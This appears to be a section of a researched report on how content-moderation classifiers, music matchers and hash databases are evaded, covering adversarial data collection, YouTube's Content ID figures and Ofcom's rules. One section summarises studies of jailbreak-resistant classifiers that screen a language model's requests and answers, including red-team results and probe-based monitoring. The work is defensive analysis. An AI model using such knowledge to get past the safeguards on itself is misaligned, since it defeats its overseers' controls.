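Platforms can also buy image classification from a large company. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI using black-box access and ordinary distortions. They started with 1,000 pornographic pictures and, of those a service flagged, counted how many it passed as safe after each distortion.

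| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Colours inverted | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Random black and white dots | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

For the dots, the researchers used the strongest version of each picture that had a structural similarity to the original of at least 0.6 out of 1. The dots are therefore easy to see, but someone posting pornography may not mind.

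Amazon's weakness to inverted colours looks avoidable, since the other two services withstood that change fairly well. Adding colour-inverted pictures to the training data would be an obvious remedy. An operator could also score both the upload and its inverted version, but this would double the computation and give each innocent picture a second chance of being wrongly flagged.

OpenAI's service missed 35% of the unsafe pictures from UnsafeBench, limited to sex, violence and self-harm, after Alecci and colleagues inverted the colours. It missed 17% after they swapped the colour channels, compared with 1.3% of the pornographic pictures. Swapping the channels hides very little, so many of the UnsafeBench pictures had probably scored only just above the threshold before the change. Some may also have been false alarms, because the researchers treated the service's original classifications as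 correct.

Their test on hateful memes has a more serious problem. OpenAI's service doesn't include hate detection for pictures, so it must have flagged the memes for sex, violence or self-harm. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how well it detects hateful memes from the 21% that passed after colour inversion.

Redrawing a picture can also defeat a classifier. Qu and colleagues made artistic and grid-shaped versions of 17 unsafe photographs and checked that the content was still there. Three classifiers trained only on real photographs generally did worse as the artistic style became stronger or the grid finer. The sample is tiny, but the result fits their finding that several classifiers are less accurate on AI-generated pictures than on photographs.

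### Attacks written by people

Computed perturbations suit text less well than pictures, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while raising a pixel's brightness by one level doesn't change what a picture shows. Researchers have therefore asked people to write messages that fool the current classifier, retrained it on those messages, and repeated the process, a method called adversarial data collection.

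Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They paid workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest one marked it as safe.

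The researchers collected 1,000 messages that fooled a classifier in each of three rounds. For comparison, they collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The adversarial messages contained much less swearing but more negation and figurative language.

The workers' average score fell from 4.6 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The table compares the final classifiers by their F1 score for offensive messages.

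| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained on ordinary messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary new messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier's scores of zero were guaranteed, since the researchers kept only messages that had fooled it. Comparing the two retrained versions is fairer, and the one trained on adversarial messages did much better than the one trained on ordinary messages. However, it had been trained on other messages from the same three rounds as the test messages.

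Retraining also made false alarms more common. On the Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85% to 71% while recall rose from 82% to 86%. Dinan and colleagues had asked the workers only for offensive messages and took their safe examples from friendly small talk, so the classifier was trained on few harmless messages that looked offensive.

In a fourth round, the workers wrote replies within a conversation, where earlier messages can make an otherwise harmless sentence cruel. Their average score rose again, to 2.9. The classifiers may have done worse than this score suggests. According to the paper's appendix, 77% of these messages passed both classifiers, which should give an average of about 4.7 with two tries per point. In the earlier rounds, the pass rates and average scores are consistent. Retraining with the conversation included raised the F1 score on such replies to 66.4, compared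 with 59.0 for the same network trained without it.

### Hate speech over four rounds

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran a larger project in which 20 trained annotators tried to cause classifier errors in both directions, writing hateful messages that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked hateful. The team collected 41,255 entries. From the second round on, half of the new entries were minimal edits that turned a hateful message into a harmless one or the reverse.

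The table shows how often annotators fooled the classifier they faced in each round. The last column gives each classifier's F1 score on messages from the fourth round, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. None of the four classifiers was trained on these messages.

| Round | Attempts that fooled the classifier | Score on round 4 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
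| 3 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

The second classifier was harder to fool than the first but no better on the fourth round's messages. Nearly all of the improvement on those messages came from adding the second round's data. In that round, the annotators had a list of known weaknesses to exploit and wrote minimal edits for the first time. The kind of example evidently mattered more than the number of rounds, since a classifier trained on the second round alone scored 74.9, while one trained on the fourth round's own training messages scored 69.6.

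Fooling rates from different rounds aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators gained experience and their instructions changed, so the later classifiers may have improved more than the nearly level rates show. Still, annotators fooled the last classifier in more than a quarter of their attempts. Over the whole project, they succeeded in 18% of attempts that used threats and 46% of those that used subtle or implied abuse.

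Vidgen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short messages. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The second classifier wrongly flagged a third of the harmless messages, but the last flagged only 7%, which suggests that collecting both kinds of error helped. However, the list of weaknesses given to annotators resembled the ones HateCheck tests for, so HateCheck isn't a fully independent test. Despite the last classifier's high score on this fixed test, people still fooled it in 28% of live attempts.

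### What later experiments found

Neither project showed whether adversarial messages help more than ordinary ones on test data from other sources. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied this issue in programs that answer questions about short texts, in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers either to write questions that fooled a program or to write questions with no program involved. Training on the adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests but worsened them on 12 varied ordinary ones.

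One round of adversarial training may not be enough. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on a task in which a program decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. For the first four rounds, ordinary examples produced the more accurate program. By the end, the program trained on adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, on a test written by experts who had not tried to fool it. However, the workers' examples were all based on the same ten or so paragraphs, so the program could cover its subject far more fully than a hate-speech classifier could.

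In a later safety experiment, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), people used software tools to find passages about injuries that a classifier missed. Retraining on these passages made the classifier harder to attack without the loss of ordinary performance that Dinan and colleagues had seen. The remaining misses also seemed milder. In samples of ten, the worst passage that fooled the original classifier described the loss of a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. This matters to a platform because letting through a vague allusion does less harm than letting through an explicit threat.

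### Computed and written attacks compared

Adversarial training with computed perturbations needs no human labelling, because the changes are too small to affect the correct label. The main resource it requires is computing time. But it isn't designed to protect against a redrawn picture or a reworded threat.

People who write examples to fool a classifier can try any change that keeps the harmful meaning, including irony, allusion and references to current events. But they cover only what occurs to them, and nobody knows how much they miss. Other people must check their labels, which is expensive. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months to collect some 150,000 questions, a third of which were written without a model to fool. Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour for four months of work, and had to look after them because the work involved reading and writing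 hateful text.

The number of examples matters too. Wallace and colleagues' annotators wrote 11,000 sentences by each method, but only 6,911 of the adversarial ones were usable after checking, compared with 7,684 of the ordinary ones. A gradient search, by contrast, can generate as many adversarial pictures as the training needs.

### Classifiers that screen language models

A language model can write and label training examples, which removes much of the human labour. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, used this method to train classifiers meant to stop people from obtaining information about weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers target jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Unlike classifiers that check finished uploads, they judge what a user asks and what the model answers.

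In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model then wrote requests and answers on both kinds of topic. Other programs translated and reworded them, disguised them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generated new attacks. The researchers added harmless requests to limit false alarms.

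They trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a public competition that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. About 180 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it in total. None found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of normal traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

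The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% without them. The share of normal conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. With a broader constitution, closer to the prototype's, the false-positive rate was about 1.7%.

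The two results come from different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack also refused nearly half of its traffic, and the system with few refusals was tested only on attacks prepared in advance. The researchers also used their collection of attacks to choose the thresholds, which may have raised the 95% figure somewhat.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the original design with three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Paid testers again tried to get answers to forbidden questions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

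| System | Computing cost compared with the original | Serious vulnerabilities | Normal traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system runs a small classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal activity as it generates text. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed that activity. About 5.5% of traffic goes to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more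 than either does alone.

The saving in computation is very large and hardly depends on chance. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the original design, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result is no evidence that the final version is more robust than the two-stage system. The tests also used different testers, language models and rewards.

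Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own measurements suggest a smaller improvement, from 0.073% for the original design, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. These rates include justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower.

Specialists have since found ways past both the original design and the two-stage system.

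Upload platforms could generate training examples from written rules and screen uploads with a cheap first-stage classifier. They can't use a probe in the same way, because an upload doesn't include the internal activations of any model that may have generated it. A platform could run the upload through its own model and probe that model's activations, but it would have to pay to run the model.

### Evasion absent from the training

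Sharma and colleagues measured the 95% on 5,681 attacks built from methods and text changes that they had left out of the data augmentation, some of them entirely new. The classifiers generally improved with more kinds of alteration in the training, more training data and larger networks. These results are stronger evidence that training protects against unfamiliar attacks than the *DeePen* experiments on cloned voices, where retraining on one alteration often did little against the others. The broader training may explain the difference, though the tasks also differ greatly.

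Other language-model filters have done worse on new material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. Every filter was less accurate on the new prompts, and the smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points. Some of the published prompts may have been in the filters' training data. The new prompts were also subtler, which may explain part of the drop. With only 145 new prompts, a gap of 6.5 points could be largely chance.

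*HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors also had limited resistance to optimised changes of characters, words or sentences. Most attacks needed more than 100 queries per message, but an attacker could reduce that number by preparing the attacks on a substitute model. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the experiments with newer models and found that white-box attacks still worked. It concludes that updating the models is not enough.

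These detectors had not been retrained in rounds the way Dinan's and Vidgen's teams retrained theirs, and neither team attacked its final classifier with computed changes. Croce and colleagues' test on explicit pictures did not include redrawn ones. The published experiments therefore don't show whether training a classifier on one of these kinds of evasion protects it against the other.

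## Records from platforms and regulators

Experiments measure how often evasion succeeds under chosen conditions, but not how many people try it on a real platform. Only the platforms have the records needed to estimate that number. YouTube regularly publishes figures on Content ID, one of the largest matching systems in use.

### Claims, disputes and appeals

Content ID produced about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system, yet it accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. The table shows what happened to the claims at each stage of a dispute.

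| Stage | 2025 figure |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Appeals against a rejected dispute that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims still contested at the end of YouTube's process | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits over those claims | fewer than 1%, so at most 106 |

The 8.7 million successful disputes amount to 0.35% of all claims, but this is not Content ID's error rate. According to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, uploaders win a dispute if the claimant withdraws the claim or doesn't reply in time. A rights holder who overlooks the notice therefore loses a valid claim. In other cases, the matcher may have identified the song correctly, but the uploader had permission to use it.

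Many wrong claims may also go undisputed. Rights holders chose to earn money from more than 90% of claims, which leaves the video online, and an uploader who earns nothing from a video has little reason to object. By contrast, uploaders appealed 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID.

Part of that difference may come from false claims made through the web form. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of web-form requests to be probable false assertions of ownership, and they found attempted abuse over ten times as often in the web form as in the other copyright tools. The low dispute rate for Content ID is therefore only weak evidence that its matcher is accurate.

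Better evidence comes from uploading music whose owners are already known. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos privately. They judged the technology behind Content ID to be advanced but had reservations about the institutional arrangements around it.

### Copies that leave no record

If a detector misses a copy, there is no claim to count and no dispute to resolve. Leaving aside false matches, the published total depends on two unknown numbers:

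claims = copies uploaded × recall.

A rising number of claims is no evidence that the detector is keeping up with evasion, because claims also rise when people upload more copies. The 14% growth in 2025 could have happened even if evasion had cut recall from 90% to 80%, as long as people uploaded 28% more copies. It could also have happened if recall had risen from 80% to 90% and people had uploaded about 1% more. (These recall figures are invented.)

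Manual claims provide limited evidence of what YouTube's Content ID system misses. Some rights holders can search YouTube themselves and claim copies that the system did not detect, according to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. They made about 6.9 million such claims in 2024, or 0.31% of the total, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

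These 6.9 million claims don't measure evasion. Content ID may have missed a copy because the owner never supplied a reference file, or because the copied passage was shorter than the owner's settings required for a match. Owners also miss copies they don't look for, and a song with a new title and a different speed is hard to find by searching. A low number of manual claims could mean that Content ID misses little or that few people check.

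TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads, many of them from July 2024 to May 2025, with more than 250 million views in total. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new version of *Lilo & Stitch*, which came out in late May 2025. One critic quoted in the article doubted that Content ID was working as intended, and a YouTube spokesperson replied that it had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year.

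Both numbers can be right because the spokesperson's total excludes anything the system did not flag. The view counts show that many people saw films the system missed, but not why it missed them. Some uploaders may have altered the picture or sound, while other films may have had no reference file yet.

The published copyright figures include no estimate of how many copies YouTube misses. YouTube could make one by having people check a random sample of unflagged uploads. If one in 1,000 were a missed copy, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, enough for a rough estimate. The checkers would have to recognise the works, which would be difficult for obscure music. They could also note how each copy had been changed, to distinguish copies that evaded detection from copies of works missing from the database.

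### Evasion outside the laboratory

In *Stealthy Porn*, the clearest early study of evasion in everyday use, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million pictures from social media and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to get past classifiers of explicit content. People could plainly see the noise and distortion, but the pictures were still explicit enough to attract customers. The count is a minimum, because it includes only pictures that the researchers' own program recognised.

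The advertisers therefore had little reason to use the faint perturbations that most laboratory attacks produce. Alecci and colleagues' 2026 tests of commercial services confirmed that visible noise still works.

*‘We were just being ripped off’* (Brown, 2026) describes a copied song with changes that anyone can hear. "Run Run River", which spread in April 2026 and gained tens of millions of plays, was a copy of "Angels Above Me", a 2019 single by the Californian reggae band Stick Figure. Someone had used AI to change the lead vocal, sped the song up and added a dance-music kick drum. The band's team spent weeks getting copies taken down.

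The song also reached number two on Shazam, so Shazam was identifying the altered version under its new title. This is unsurprising, because peak-based fingerprints tolerate speed changes poorly. It is unclear from this case whether any copyright filter compared the two songs and missed the match, or whether nobody ran such a check.

The speed change and the added drum are ordinary distortions. Nothing in the case suggests that the bootleggers computed a perturbation against a detector. The distinction between the two is not always clear, because someone who tries one speed after another until an upload gets through is optimising by hand. But they need only an audio editor to do this, not a stand-in model or a gradient.

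Ofcom found the same gap in the evidence on image hashes in 2022. Researchers had demonstrated deliberate attacks, but there was little evidence of how well these would scale to real systems. Criminals may not bother with optimised perturbations while cropping or changing the speed works. They may also be using them unnoticed, because a good perturbation is hard to see or hear and the detector does not record it. Reports from the public will therefore contain more crude alterations than subtle ones.

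### Human music labelled as AI-generated

Wrongful flags are easier to observe than misses, because the person affected usually complains. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, November 2026) describes human-made songs that detectors, including SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud, labelled as AI-generated. The most affected genres were darkwave, post-punk and electronic music, including electronic tracks from the 1980s. Drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals seem to raise the risk.

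These detectors are content classifiers that estimate from a track's sound how likely it is that AI produced it. Their input doesn't include any information about how the musician made the track. A musician accused of copying can ask to hear the original and compare the two, but one accused of using AI has no original to compare with and may have to produce project files or early takes instead.

Boisvert's report establishes that these mistakes happen, but it gives no error rates. Each mistake is becoming more harmful as services penalise tracks labelled as AI-generated. Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that YouTube is excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations, and Tidal will ban them from 9 December. Smaller record labels and distributors often rely on automatic detectors too, and one wrong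 result may lose an independent musician income, listeners and reputation. In *The AI Purge Has Begun*, Gouveia (2026) complained in October that the industry's screening was already deleting real artists' work.

Hardening a detector by lowering its threshold can make this worse. With a lower threshold, Dugelay and colleagues' detector would catch more pitch-shifted AI-generated tracks but also flag more human music. A service that only labels tracks for its staff to check might accept that trade-off, but one that removes songs automatically would wrongly take down more songs by human musicians.

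### The Shokin case

No one has identified a detection error in another dispute that became public in November 2026. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reported that a company founded the year before had claimed a five-year-old recording by the musician Samantha Shokin. She had sung a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" and posted it on YouTube, where it gained about 125,000 views.

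TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that Shokin first discovered that Loopmasters was selling her voice in a sample pack and that DJs had used it in dozens of songs. Loopmasters apologised and arranged royalties. In October, YouTube took down her original video after a copyright complaint from Media Nov Records, a music distributor. Her two counter-notifications failed, and the distributor did not answer her messages.

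Media Nov responded only after Gault's publication, 404 Media, contacted it. It asked Shokin for proof of ownership, then withdrew the complaint minutes later, saying the video had "not generated revenue or received views". YouTube restored the video about a day later. Media Nov said it was not giving up any rights and referred to a well-known arrangement of the song by the composer Philip Koutev, but it did not say which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint.

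The case therefore does not show how often Content ID confuses two recordings. An automatic match may not have played a part, and if one did, it could have been correct, since dozens of newer songs contained Shokin's voice. The ownership claim was wrong, and the complaints process did not correct it until a journalist stepped in. A single case also cannot show how often this happens, but YouTube considers 6% of web-form requests probable false claims, which suggests that it isn't unique.

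A matcher that is harder to evade would not have helped Shokin. If someone registers another person's recording as their own, a stronger matcher finds more copies of it, including altered ones, and applies the wrong owner's instructions to all of them.

Databases of harmful images have a similar weakness. Ofcom noted in its 2022 overview that outsiders may be unable to check why a hash is in a database, because the original picture is missing or illegal to possess. Someone could add an innocent picture by mistake or on purpose, and every service that uses the database would block it.

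### What operators disclose about hardening

On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced a tool that detects AI imitations of singing voices. Diab (2026) explains in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that it scans YouTube for AI-generated content simulating a participating artist's voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the content up. Flynn adds that the tool follows the model of Content ID, except that artists can't yet earn money from what it finds.

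Neither Diab's description of the tool nor Flynn's interview with Diab gives an error rate or any result for recordings altered to escape detection. Outsiders therefore can't judge how robust the tool is, although the *DeePen* experiments on cloned voices give good reason to ask.

The new tool also has a harder task than a music matcher, because it has to recognise whose voice a recording resembles and decide whether AI produced it. If it flags only recordings that meet both conditions, an evader has to defeat only one of the two checks. Disguising the voice would spoil the imitation for listeners, but removing the traces of synthesis might leave the voice intact. The tool also has to avoid flagging human singers who happen to sound like a star.

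YouTube's disclosures about Content ID follow the same pattern. Google says it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in its copyright tools, and it publishes figures on claims, disputes and payments. Payments had passed $12 billion by the end of 2024. These figures describe the size of the operation but do not include recall on copies altered by ordinary distortions or deliberate attacks.

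Ofcom's overview notes that many published attacks need a copy of the hash function or knowledge of an entry in the database, so operators can protect a system by keeping both secret. But attackers may still infer how a hidden hash function works if they can submit files of their choice and see the results. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors that the operator could fix.

A company can publish test results without revealing its detector, as Anthropic did for the classifiers that screen its language models. A platform that feared showing attackers which alterations work could publish one combined recall figure for a set of attacks and keep the details private.

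### Ofcom's rules on hash matching

Regulators could require such figures. In May 2026, the British regulator Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent (*Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). The measure covers pornography sites, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly British users if the risk of such abuse is high, as well as large services at medium or high risk. Ofcom expected it to take effect in autumn 2026.

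Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a service should use a "suitable" hash function and an appropriate, regularly updated set of hashes. It should balance precision and recall, review that balance at least every six months and keep a written record of its reasons. It should also protect the hash database from unauthorised access and interference.

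The draft names three matters that a service must take into account when it sets the balance:

- the risk of intimate image abuse on the service, including any available information on how common it is
- the share of detected content that is a false positive
- how well the service identifies false positives.

A service can measure the second and third by reviewing what its matcher flags. None of the three measures the share of abuse images that the matcher misses, which determines recall. The draft does not require services to test their matchers on altered copies, whether the alterations are ordinary or deliberate. A service could decide that a "suitable" hash function is one that has passed such a test, but it could also comply without running one.

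The draft sets an even lower standard for video. If a service's set of hashes doesn't support perceptual matching of video, the service may use cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files. This exception is understandable where no perceptual hashes exist, but it lets a service follow the measure with a detector that has no resistance to evasion.

The draft includes stronger protections against wrongful flags. When an unverified perceptual hash produces its first match at a given setting, the service must treat the match as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. Services should also take reasonable steps to remove hashes of images that turn out not to show abuse. These safeguards would catch some of the bad database entries that Ofcom warned about in 2022.

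The emphasis on false positives reflects a legal constraint. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* argues that a few false positives are enough to interfere disproportionately with free expression. But a service that knows only its false-positive rate can't tell how much more abuse it would miss with a stricter threshold.

### Accreditation without an attack test

Ofcom has a separate power to order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out Ofcom's advice on how accurate such technology must be. Assessors would audit each product under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

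The developer supplies the evidence, and each answer earns 0, 1 or 5 points. Ofcom's illustrative questions on technical performance require developers to report the false-positive rate, while the false-negative rate is one of several other measures they may report. The questions also cover unusual cases, data unlike the training data, and how performance varies with image resolution, video frame rate or audio sample rate. Such testing would reveal many weaknesses to ordinary distortions.

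During the consultation, Britain's National Crime Agency asked for technology that can adapt when offenders change their methods. Ofcom replied that the comments on robustness had merit and that its objectives already covered many of them. The examples in its reply are about technology working reliably across different services and devices and under heavy demand, not about detecting files altered to escape detection.

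Ofcom also decided against recommending independent performance tests. Its standards are principles without minimum scores, so a product does not have to reach a stated recall under attack. Developers can submit results from their own tests against deliberate evasion as evidence, but no assessor would independently attack the product as part of the accreditation.

Some respondents wanted more uniform testing. Videntifier, which makes matching software, suggested a standard test database. The National Crime Agency saw value in testing every product on the same real abuse material, but asked who could lawfully supply and store it. Ofcom's advice does not require a particular dataset. A shared dataset would make it easier to compare products on ordinary distortions and known attacks, but each product would still need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

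Ofcom is now enforcing its rules more actively. It opened a programme on intimate images in September 2026 and investigations into two adult services in October, and in November it announced stronger measures against child sexual abuse material, according to Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026). The six-monthly reviews in the hash-matching measure would be a good time to test for evasion. A service could add hashes of harmless pictures to a separate test database, alter the pictures, and measure how many of the altered copies its matcher still finds at its normal operating threshold.
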